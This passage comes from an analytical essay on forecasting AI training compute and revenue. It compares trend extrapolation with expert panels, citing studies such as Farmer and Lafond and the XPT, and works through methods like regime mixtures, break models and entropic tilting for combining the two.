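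Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as the formula gives, probably because good and bad years come in runs. They extended the model to allow for this.

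The correction for correlated yearly shocks matters most for unlikely outcomes. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15. Continuing that trend from $0.82 a watt in 2013 gives about $0.15 in 2030. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Treating the yearly shocks as independent would have lowered that chance to about 1%.

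Their forecasts improved as the window grew, up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail. Some of the series contain breaks, but these were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts overall. A break in the training compute trend would have caused a much larger error. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that deep learning cut the doubling time from about 20 months to six, so someone who extended the older trend for five years after the change would have ended up too low by a factor of 128.

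There are two other reasons to expect larger errors in AI. First, technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs, and the largest training runs grow faster than any technology in the cost data improved. Second, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through one of those histories could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hardly depend on which series they include, but the trends they tested still mostly continued.

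Adding a cause of progress to a trend model improves its forecasts surprisingly little. Wright's law, proposed in 1936, ties a technology's cost to the total amount produced instead of to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first, with the plain time trend close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is little reason for confidence in a forecast.

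### The XPT forecasters and two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's participants with two such rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, on the 38 questions that had resolved by its 2025 study. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. They did better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

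Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend. Extrapolating the trend would therefore have worked at least as well as relying on a single XPT forecaster, but there was no clear reason to choose either the trend or the panel's median over the other.

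It is hard to say how much of this carries over to AI. Many of the questions asked about unlikely events, and none of those events happened. Suppose ten questions concern independent events that each have a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%,

and in that case a rule that gives them all zero beats a forecaster who correctly says 5%. If exactly one happens, the forecaster wins, but only by an average Brier score of 0.0925 to 0.1. A good result for the no-change rule on such questions is therefore almost no evidence about abrupt shifts, which neither rule can ever predict.

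Many of the other questions concerned quantities that change slowly, but training compute grows so fast that a forecast of no change would be wrong by a factor of five within a year. For the fast-growing AI series, trend extrapolation is the only rule worth comparing with expert forecasts.

Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that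 year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

A rule that predicts little change would probably have done well on the climate questions and badly on the AI ones, but a pooled score doesn't show this difference. For AI, the study is a modest reason to trust trend extrapolation over any one person's estimate.

### Energy costs

The closest test outside AI is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). It covers six energy technologies that had both formal expert forecasts and enough past data to fit models. The team produced model forecasts as of various past years, predicting costs from either time or installed capacity, and compared the model and expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The longest horizon was ten years.

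The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, probably in part because they were wider. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, one of the institutes behind the study, adds that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of technology forecasts more generally have found the same overconfidence.

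Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suspect a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. For example, a technical brief from Berkeley Lab estimates that the recent learning rate for onshore wind, the fall in cost with each doubling of experience, was 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate. A trend fitted to the older data would therefore have underestimated how fast costs fell. Experts surveyed in 2015 did not foresee it either, and costs fell below even the level to which they gave a 10% chance.

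The researchers warn against concluding that models usually win, because they could compare only a few technologies and some of the experts' forecasts did include the actual cost. The six technologies are also related, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The finding about width is more likely to apply to AI because it agrees with those earlier reviews. AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake when they forecast 2025 revenue.

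### The 2018 compute trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend gives one of the worst forecasts in the field.

AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in the analysis, used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days according to Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. That is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. From its publication in October 2017 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is 65 months, so the trend implied growth of

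2^(65 / 3.4) ≈ 570,000 times,

to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of roughly 4,600. At Google's advertised cloud prices in 2021, such a run would have cost nearly $480 billion.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they could not tell from past trends how long the growth would last, though they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder who presumably knew more about upcoming training runs than almost anyone, was more confident. Carey quotes him telling a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology.

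Nearly half of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the starting point. The random-walk method starts from the latest value, which was AlphaGo Zero, far above the trend. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended a trend line with the same doubling time, and their line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021. Continuing it to March 2023 gives about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 80 times too high rather than 4,600 times. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate for technology costs, but a series of record-breaking projects is different because one company's extravagant experiment doesn't raise the level from which everyone else continues.

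The rest of the error comes from the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of six months and concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the speed of growth by about a factor of two. Doubling GPT-3's training compute every six months gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, three-quarters of the estimate for GPT-4. A forecaster using this method in 2022 could therefore have come close, though starting from other models could have given a worse forecast.

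A proper error band would also have shown how uncertain it was to forecast five years ahead from five years of data. If training compute was as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing, the most erratic series in Farmer and Lafond's data, the formula with a five-year window gives a typical error of a factor of about 50 by March 2023. An error as large as a factor of 4,600 would still have had a probability of about 4%.

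### Predictions that growth would soon end

Several researchers saw that growth this fast had to stop, and calculated when.

Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. If compute grew tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five to six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years. These were upper limits, and Carey noted that the trend could end sooner.

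Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation in January 2022. On their trend line, a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and thought it might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days rather than the 20,000 the trend predicted.

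Later that year, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* applied the argument to the slower doubling time of six months. The argument was that spending on compute could not grow much faster than the economy for many years, so growth in compute would eventually return to roughly Moore's law, the old pace of improvement in chips. Another version of the post, *Projecting compute trends in machine learning*, describes its projections as naive extrapolations that are unlikely to be particularly good predictions.

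| Forecast | Growth it examined | Expected end of that growth | Growth between later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | About tenfold a year | 2022 to 2028 at the latest | 2.4-fold a year, AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Doubling every 3.4 months | By 2024 or 2025, perhaps already over | 4.5-fold a year, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Doubling every six months | Not sustainable for many years | Fourfold a year, GPT-4 to Grok 4 |

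Carey was right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, and so were Lohn and Musser. But the largest training runs never came near the budget limits in their calculations, so those limits can't have ended it. More likely, the estimated growth rate was too high from the start because it was based on a short period that ended with an outlier.

Lohn and Musser also concluded that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and applications than on more compute. They accepted that compute would keep growing, but advised policymakers to prioritize talented researchers over outspending rivals on computing power. Their calculation did not support so large a change of emphasis. It ruled out growth of more than tenfold a year, but not fourfold growth, which was enough to multiply training compute by about 1,600 between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

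Budget limits also give much more precise dates for fast trends than for slow ones. If costs double every 3.4 months, a company that can afford ten times as much as expected keeps up for only another 11 months. This is why Lohn and Musser did not need precise assumptions. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, their date for when one model would cost a year's GDP moved only from June 2026 to May 2027. If costs triple each year, the same tenfold error about budgets shifts the date by 25 months. Starting from the $4.6 million that GPT-3 probably cost in 2020, tripling reaches Carey's $20 billion around the start of 2028, and by then the big companies' budgets may be many times what they were in 2018.

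Some people extrapolated the slowdown instead. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, written after GPT-4 came out, observed that growth in the largest models seemed to have slowed. It calculated that their compute would grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade at that pace. Grok 4 came 28 months after GPT-4 and used 25 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost half of the projected growth in about a third of the time.

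### When each method has the advantage

A trend is hardest to beat when the data cover a longer period than the forecast and the experts know little that the data don't already reflect. Forecasting training compute two years ahead comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, with usable data going back to at least 2018. Anthropic's revenue doesn't, since the company's disclosed figures for 2023 to 2025 contain only two yearly changes and Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error band needs more than three. An analyst can still extrapolate from those figures, but has to take the error band from somewhere else, such as the histories of other fast-growing companies. Monthly run rates provide more observations, but few independent ones.

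Experts have an advantage over trend extrapolation when they know about an event that the data don't yet show, such as a cut in Microsoft's guidance, a pause in training at OpenAI or a new question in the Census Bureau's survey. They can also recognise a misleading data point. In 2018, a specialist could have explained that AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing millions of games against itself, which developers of most other systems had no reason to copy.

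Experts also have an advantage when simple arithmetic shows that a trend can't last through the forecast period. Adoption can't pass 100%, and nobody was going to spend $480 billion on GPT-4. But the people who found such limits for compute tended to predict too little growth afterwards. An expert who identifies a limit should therefore say how fast growth could still be once it takes effect. Under the limit on the length of training runs, for example, compute could still grow about 3.6-fold a year.

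Neither trend extrapolation nor experts did well when policy and markets changed the whole energy sector at once, and a financial crash could do the same to AI. OpenAI found that the AI winters, past periods when interest and funding collapsed, had little effect on the growth of training compute. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because training runs were cheap in those decades and researchers could continue them on small budgets. Today's largest runs need data centres that the big technology companies can barely pay for out of their operating cash flow, and no trend fitted to data since 2012 includes a year in which that money ran out.

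## How to combine expert estimates with a trend

A trend fitted only to good years can't be used to estimate the chance of a bad year, so forecasters have to get that estimate elsewhere, usually from experts. Several methods combine the trend with expert estimates, and they differ mainly in how much of the experts' views the final forecast reflects.

One invented example illustrates all of them. The training compute of the largest run has grown fivefold a year. Annual growth varies around that rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6. If the trend continues, compute will grow 25-fold over the next two years. A panel of experts sees a 75% chance that fivefold growth continues, a 20% chance that it drops to 1.5-fold a year and a 5% chance that it rises to tenfold. When the forecaster asks for a single number, the panel answers 16-fold over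 two years, or fourfold a year. This is close to the geometric mean of the three growth rates, weighted by the panel's probabilities.

### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

The simplest method takes a weighted average of the two forecasts' logarithms:

log(combined) = w × log(trend) + (1 − w) × log(experts).

With equal weights, the trend's 25-fold growth over two years and the experts' 16-fold growth have a logarithmic average of √(25 × 16) = 20-fold. An ordinary average gives 20.5-fold. The choice of scale matters more when the forecasts are far apart. If the experts expected only a doubling, the logarithmic average would be about 7-fold and the ordinary average 13.5-fold, which is much closer to the trend.

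This method needs only two numbers, and there is some evidence that it works. Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990) compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the model and the manager beat using either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of variation that the forecasts explained, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that gives the model and the manager equal weight. Combining them probably helped because managers notice unusual events, while a model treats similar cases alike.

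Five situations are a small sample, and business forecasts like these seldom involve two very different possible futures. In the example, the 20-fold average doesn't show that the panel sees a one-in-five chance of growth closer to twofold. If that happened, a company that had ordered chips for 20-fold growth would have far too many.

### Weights from past errors

If one source has been more accurate, it seems sensible to give it more weight. The weight that minimises the expected squared error is

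w = (σₑ² − c) / (σₑ² + σₜ² − 2c),

where w is the trend's weight, σₜ and σₑ are the typical errors of the trend and the experts, and c is the covariance of their errors. The formula assumes that neither source is biased.

Suppose typical two-year errors on the logarithmic scale have been 0.3 for the trend and 0.4 for the experts (factors of 2 and 2.5). If the errors are independent, the trend gets a weight of 64% and the combined forecast is 21-fold instead of 20-fold. The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for equal weights, so even knowing the errors exactly would barely improve accuracy.

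Nobody knows exactly how accurate each source is. With ten resolved forecasts from each, two equally accurate sources would get estimated weights outside 25–75% about one time in ten. Correlated errors make this problem worse. If the correlation were 0.8, which is plausible when the experts look at the same chart, the formula would give the experts a weight of −10%. The forecaster would then move away from the experts' estimate because of a small and uncertain difference in past accuracy.

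Economists have repeatedly found since the 1980s that simple averages of forecasts often beat more complicated combinations, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) also describes an established pattern in which optimised weights do not generally outperform equal ones. The usual explanation, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that the weights have to be estimated from limited data, and the estimation errors cancel the theoretical gain.

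Like Cooke's method, these weights are weak for abrupt shifts because they mostly favor whoever did best in years without one. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also mentions research in which the advantage of complicated methods became unclear once the data included a financial crisis. Equal weights are the better choice until several dozen fairly independent AI forecasts have resolved.

### A mixture of growth regimes

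A mixture keeps the panel's three futures separate. If y is the logarithm of total growth over two years, its probability density is

f(y) = 0.75 N(y; 1.40, 0.28) + 0.20 N(y; 0.35, 0.28) + 0.05 N(y; 2.00, 0.28),

where N(y; m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The means are twice the logarithms of 5, 1.5 and 10. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28, because two independent years of scatter add up. This version assumes that any shift begins at once and lasts for both years.

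| Percentile of two-year growth | Trend alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 8.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 25th | 16-fold | 9.6-fold |
| 50th | 25-fold | 21-fold |
| 75th | 39-fold | 37-fold |
| 95th | 73-fold | 87-fold |

Including the possible shifts lowers the median by only 15% but cuts the 5th percentile to about a sixth of its value. The chance that compute grows no more than fivefold in two years rises from 0.7% to 18%. A reader who compared only the medians would conclude that the panel's estimates barely changed the forecast.

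The weights matter much more once new data arrive. Suppose growth in the first year turns out to be twofold. That is 0.40 below the trend on the logarithmic scale, or two standard deviations, but only 0.12 above the slowdown rate. The densities of the bell curves at that point, leaving out a constant that they share, are 0.138 for the trend, 0.823 for the slowdown and 0.002 for the acceleration. Bayes' rule multiplies each by its prior weight:

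P(slowdown) = (0.20 × 0.823) / (0.75 × 0.138 + 0.20 × 0.823 + 0.05 × 0.002) ≈ 61%.

If the panel had given the slowdown only 10%, and the trend 85%, the result would have been about 41%. Before the observation, raising the slowdown's probability from 10% to 20% lowered the two-year median only from 24-fold to 21-fold. After the observation, the same change lowers the median forecast for the second year's growth from 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold. A prior is therefore worth debating even when it barely changes today's forecast.

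A mixture needs a growth rate and a weight for every regime, and surveys rarely collect either. A mixture also omits whatever the forecaster didn't think of. The one here gives only about a 2% chance that compute will be lower in two years than it is now, because none of its regimes represents a collapse.

### A break model with the experts' probability

Shifts don't all begin on the day of the forecast. A break model gives each year its own chance of one. If h is the yearly break probability, the chance that the first break comes in year j is

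h × (1 − h)^(j − 1).

Suppose the panel's 25% is its chance of a shift at any time in the two years. Then the annual chance is h = 1 − √0.75 ≈ 13%. Some shifts now affect only the second year, so the 5th percentile rises from 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold, the 95th falls from 87-fold to 80-fold, and the median stays at about 21-fold. Over five years, the same h implies a 51% chance of at least one shift. The wording of the panel's question therefore matters more over longer horizons.

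*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) develops a full model of this kind. The model divides the past into regimes and treats the parameters of each one as draws from a common distribution. After a future break, it draws new parameters from that distribution, so the spread of past regimes determines how different the next one could be. The forecast is an average over all possible break dates, weighted by their probability.

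Pesaran and colleagues tested the model on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They fitted it to monthly data from 1947 to 1997, in which they found six breaks, and forecast the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points. Three methods that didn't allow for future breaks had larger errors: 2.06 points for a model fitted to the full sample, 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years, and 2.04 for one that gave old data less weight. However, all the forecasts started from December 1997, and interest rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of a new break. The result therefore shows that the method can help when a break comes, but not how much accuracy it loses in the many periods without one.

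Experts can enter the model through its prior for the probability of staying in the current regime, a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The expected yearly break probability is

b / (a + b),

and a + b measures how many years of evidence the estimate is worth. With a = 6.5 and b = 1, the experts' estimate is 13% and counts for as much as 7.5 years of data. Five more years without a break would lower it to 1 / (7.5 + 5) = 8%.

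The weakness is that there are few past breaks to learn from. Pesaran and colleagues could estimate how much regimes differ from seven of them. Training compute has had perhaps two or three regimes, and AI revenue has had none that everyone would accept. Estimates of the size of the next shift would therefore have to come from experts or from other industries. Pesaran and colleagues found that most of their priors hardly affected the results, but a prior that allowed too little variation between regimes forced the estimates for all of them towards the average. With only two or three regimes, that prior would largely determine the forecast.

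### Tilting a model towards the experts' quantiles

Sometimes the experts have given only quantiles. Entropic tilting looks for the distribution that matches those quantiles while staying as close as possible to the model's. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. The solution has the form

f(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(τ · s(y)),

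where p is the model's density, s(y) lists the features that the experts have specified, and the numbers in τ make the new distribution match them.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, show that the solution is especially simple for quantiles. Between any two neighbouring quantiles, the method multiplies the model's density by the experts' probability for that band divided by the model's own. A panel that believed in the three regimes would give an 18% chance of growth up to fivefold over two years and an 11% chance of growth above 60-fold. Tilting the trend alone to match gives these multipliers:

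| Two-year growth | Trend's probability | Experts' probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to fivefold | 0.7% | 18% | 27 |
| Fivefold to 60-fold | 90.4% | 71% | 0.79 |
| Above 60-fold | 8.9% | 11% | 1.2 |

The tilted distribution matches the experts' probabilities exactly at fivefold and 60-fold growth, but within each band it keeps the trend model's shape. When growth in the trend model is below fivefold, it is nearly always only just below. The 5th percentile is therefore 3.8-fold after tilting, compared with 1.5-fold in the mixture, which represents what the panel believes. Tilting reproduces the panel's probability of a slowdown but understates how severe the panel thinks it could be.

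A warning sign is available. The effective sample size measures how much of the original model survives the reweighting:

1 / (sum over the bands of (experts' probability)² / (trend's probability)) ≈ 18%.

An effective sample of 18% is equivalent to keeping about 180 of 1,000 simulated futures. In one of Tallman and West's examples, raising the three quartiles by 5%, 15% and 20% left an effective sample of around 70%. Larger increases of 15%, 25% and 50% left 17%. A value as low as 18% means that the experts' view of how the world works conflicts with the model's assumptions, so the forecaster should build a model of the missing regime instead of stretching the old one to cover it.

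Tilting also doesn't check whether the experts are right. If a panel's 5th percentile is a careless guess, the tilted forecast will have exactly that 5th percentile. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) points out that imposing an outside figure on a model is a decision, and often not an inference.

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, use tilting to expose missing regimes. They took the Federal Reserve staff's baseline and alternative scenarios for US growth, turned each into a distribution by tilting the baseline, and looked for the mix that best matched a separate statistical forecast. They also added an artificial "backstop" scenario, wider than the others, to cover risks the staff had left out. The backstop received about 30% of the weight in the scenarios of December 2007, just before a severe recession, and less than 10%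 in those of December 2018. By their measure, the 2007 scenarios were 28–29% incomplete because none covered a deep enough fall in output.

The regime mixture could use such a backstop too, with a small weight and a wide spread. But Adrian and colleagues choose their weights to fit a statistical model, so a forecaster who adopted weights chosen this way and called them expert judgment would be using the model twice.

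### Counting the same evidence twice

The panel has seen the trend and may have started from it. If its members began at the trend's 25-fold and lowered their answer to 16-fold because of the risk of a slowdown, averaging the two figures equally, to get 20-fold, removes about half of their correction for no good reason. In general, if the trend already accounts for half of the experts' figure, an equal average gives the trend a total weight of 75%. This may be acceptable when the forecaster trusts the trend more, but it should be a deliberate choice. Collecting the experts' answers before showing them the extrapolation reduces the problem, though specialists will already know roughly what it shows.

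The trend's error band can already include the shifts that the experts are adding. The mixture has a scatter of 0.2 within each regime, but differences between the regimes raise its total one-year standard deviation to 0.30. If the forecaster had instead measured a scatter of 0.30 over a long history that included past breaks, adding the three regimes would raise the total to 0.38. The forecaster can represent the breaks with either one wide trend or several narrow regimes, but using both counts them twice.

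The excess width would also make a forecaster who meant to be cautious slower to recognise the slowdown. With a scatter of 0.30 inside each regime, the year of twofold growth raises the slowdown's probability only to 37%, because such a year is now fairly plausible under the trend.

The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice, which makes the forecaster update too quickly. Suppose the panel met after the year of twofold growth and put the probability of the slowdown at 61% because of it. Applying Bayes' rule to that year again would raise the probability to 90%. Similarly, the break model's five quiet years should lower h only if they came after the panel gave its estimate. Every elicited probability therefore needs a date and a note of the latest figures the experts had seen.

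### When judgment should override the model

A strict rule would avoid much of this trouble. The experts may adjust the forecast only when they have information that the model lacks, such as a signed contract for chips, a power connection that will come a year late, or an announced pause in training. A general feeling that growth "can't go on like this" wouldn't count, because past observers of the same data had it too. Adrian and colleagues argue that economic models need time to incorporate a change in the economy's structure, so short-term judgmental adjustments can be most valuable when something unique and unexpected happens.

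Evidence from economic forecasting moderately supports having forecasters adjust a model's forecasts. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from economic models before and after forecasters adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

People think they have special information far too often. The best evidence comes from Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. They collected 66,068 sales forecasts for 1,536 products from a drug maker, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. In each company, software produced a forecast, and a group of staff could then change it to account for promotions, customer news or anything else they knew. The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer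 changed 8% in one product group and 14% in the other.

| | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before and after an upward change | 29% → 40% | 32% → 65% |
| Average error before and after a downward change | 47% → 27% | 41% → 29% |
| Upward changes in the wrong direction | 34% | 51% |
| Downward changes in the wrong direction | 28% | 21% |

Downward changes made forecasts much more accurate, while upward changes made them less accurate on average. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly after upward changes, from 20% to 18%, so a minority of very bad changes caused most of the harm. The manufacturers' typical forecast was about 10% too low before an upward change and about 9% too high afterwards, so half the change would have been roughly right. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), attributes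 the pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

The manufacturers' upward changes were more reliable when they were larger. Of the larger half, 74% went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Staff presumably made large changes when they had definite news and small ones when they had a hunch. Timing alone doesn't explain the errors, because when staff had changed a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next one, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

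Laboratory studies reviewed by Fildes and colleagues suggest that people adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information, because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept making adjustments even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money. Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

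These were routine forecasts for weeks or months ahead, made by people who may have wanted their products to sell. A panel on AI capex has different incentives and could be biased in the opposite direction. But the forecasters in these studies also had thousands of results and quick feedback, which AI forecasters will seldom have. If people override too often under those conditions, there is little reason to expect more restraint from people who must wait three years to learn whether they were right.

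Even genuine inside information can mislead. Epoch AI noted investor reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less, well below the fitted trends of 3.4-fold and tenfold. Assuming that these figures refer to run rates, OpenAI's budget was closer than the trend, since its run rate had grown about 2.4-fold by the end of November. Anthropic's projection was much too low, since its run rate had already grown more than sevenfold by the end of July. Averaging each company's figure equally with its trend on a logarithmic scale gives 2.7-fold for OpenAI and 6.3-fold for Anthropic, and both averages would have been closer than the worse of the two forecasts. Two companies in one boom are too few to establish a rule, but they show why a forecaster should seldom replace the trend entirely, even with the company's own numbers.

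A better version of the rule makes people say how strong their information is. Suppose a utility announces that a large data centre will get its power a year late. The expert has to state how much more likely this news would be if a general slowdown were coming than if it weren't. An answer of three times raises the slowdown from 20% to

(0.20 × 3) / (0.20 × 3 + 0.80) ≈ 43%.

That is a large change for one delayed site, so the expert may decide that 1.2 was more accurate, which gives 23%. The announcement may also be compatible with the trend, since some sites are late every year. Often the right adjustment is to the level rather than the regime. No trend fitted beforehand included OpenAI's two-week pause, but the pause justified lowering the estimate of that company's training compute by about 6%.

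### Correcting estimates that have run low

Most past forecasts of AI costs, revenue and data centre power were too low, but multiplying the panel's estimate by the average past error would remove its whole allowance for a slowdown. That error is a factor of about 1.6 if training costs, revenue and power are weighted equally. It would raise the panel's estimate from 16-fold to 26-fold, slightly above the trend.

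Spending grew throughout the record, so we can't use it to tell which experts misjudged normal growth and which sensibly allowed for a slowdown that didn't come. Correcting new estimates for past panels' low forecasts makes sense only if those panels misjudged normal growth.

The correction is most harmful when the next shift is downward. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, compute will grow 2.25-fold in two years. The panel's estimate of 16-fold would be too high by a factor of 7, and the corrected estimate by a factor of more than 11. Correcting the weights instead of the median causes a similar problem. If the forecaster cut the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 5% and added the difference to the trend's probability, a year of twofold growth would raise the probability of a slowdown to only 25%, compared with 61% under the original weights. The forecaster would still expect fivefold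 growth despite clear evidence of a slowdown.

Biases also don't transfer well from one set of forecasts to another. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were too low on AI and too high on green hydrogen and carbon capture, so a correction factor learned from one field would have worsened forecasts in the other. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the companies they studied shared a bias and rejected the hypothesis, even though all of them forecast product sales in much the same way. Experts who have read about their past errors may already have raised their estimates, in which case a mechanical correction would adjust for the same bias twice.

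A partial correction is defensible if it applies only to growth without a shift. One way is to raise the average error factor to the power

n / (n + m),

where n is the number of independent past outcomes and m is the number that it would take to convince the forecaster halfway. With n = m = 3, the factor of 1.6 shrinks to about 1.3. Ideally, the past errors would come from forecasts of growth without a shift. Since surveys have rarely asked for those separately, the factor is itself partly a measure of slowdowns that didn't come, and the forecaster has reason to shrink it further.

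### A procedure and its sensitivity checks

For most AI series, a break model or a mixture with expert weights is the best choice, because it includes an explicit probability of a shift and its forecast can change quickly when one begins. An equally weighted logarithmic average is a reasonable fallback when the experts have given only medians.

1. Define the quantity, the data source and the date on which the forecast will resolve. State how large a change counts as a shift.
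2. Fit the trend and measure the scatter around it within regimes, leaving out the jumps between them.
3. Before showing the experts the extrapolation, ask them for the yearly chance of a shift in each direction and for the growth rate that would follow. Record the date and the latest data they had seen.
4. Compare their answers with the rate of past breaks. If the two differ greatly, ask which present facts explain the difference.
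5. Build the mixture, and include a wide backstop regime with a weight of a few per cent.
6. Accept later adjustments only for a named fact that is newer than the model's data. Write down its assumed strength and effect, and keep the unadjusted forecast.
7. When new data arrive, update the weights once. Score the combined forecast against the trend alone and against the equal average.

The sixth step lets forecasters check whether the overrides helped. Fildes and colleagues could identify the harmful changes only because the companies had kept both the original and the adjusted version of every forecast.

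The published forecast should show how the answer depends on poorly known inputs. The results below are for the three-regime mixture without a backstop.

| Assumption changed | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Slowdown's probability after a year of twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | 21-fold | 87-fold | 61% |
| Slowdown 10%, trend 85% | 2.2-fold | 24-fold | 89-fold | 41% |
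| Slowdown 30%, trend 65% | 1.2-fold | 18-fold | 85-fold | 73% |
| Acceleration 10%, trend 70% | 1.5-fold | 22-fold | 113-fold | 63% |
| Yearly scatter of 0.15 | 1.6-fold | 22-fold | 71-fold | 86% |
| Yearly scatter of 0.30 | 1.2-fold | 20-fold | 136-fold | 37% |
| Growth of 2.5-fold in a slowdown | 4.0-fold | 21-fold | 87-fold | 63% |

The median stays between 18-fold and 24-fold throughout, which could easily give a false sense of security. Doubling the yearly scatter from 0.15 to 0.30 changes the forecaster's response to bad news more than tripling the prior probability of a slowdown does, yet forecasters tend to argue about the prior and take the scatter from whatever data they have. Raising the assumed growth rate during a slowdown hardly affects how quickly the forecaster would recognise one, but it nearly triples the 5th percentile. A lender who needs to know how bad things could get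 should therefore ask the experts about that rate first.
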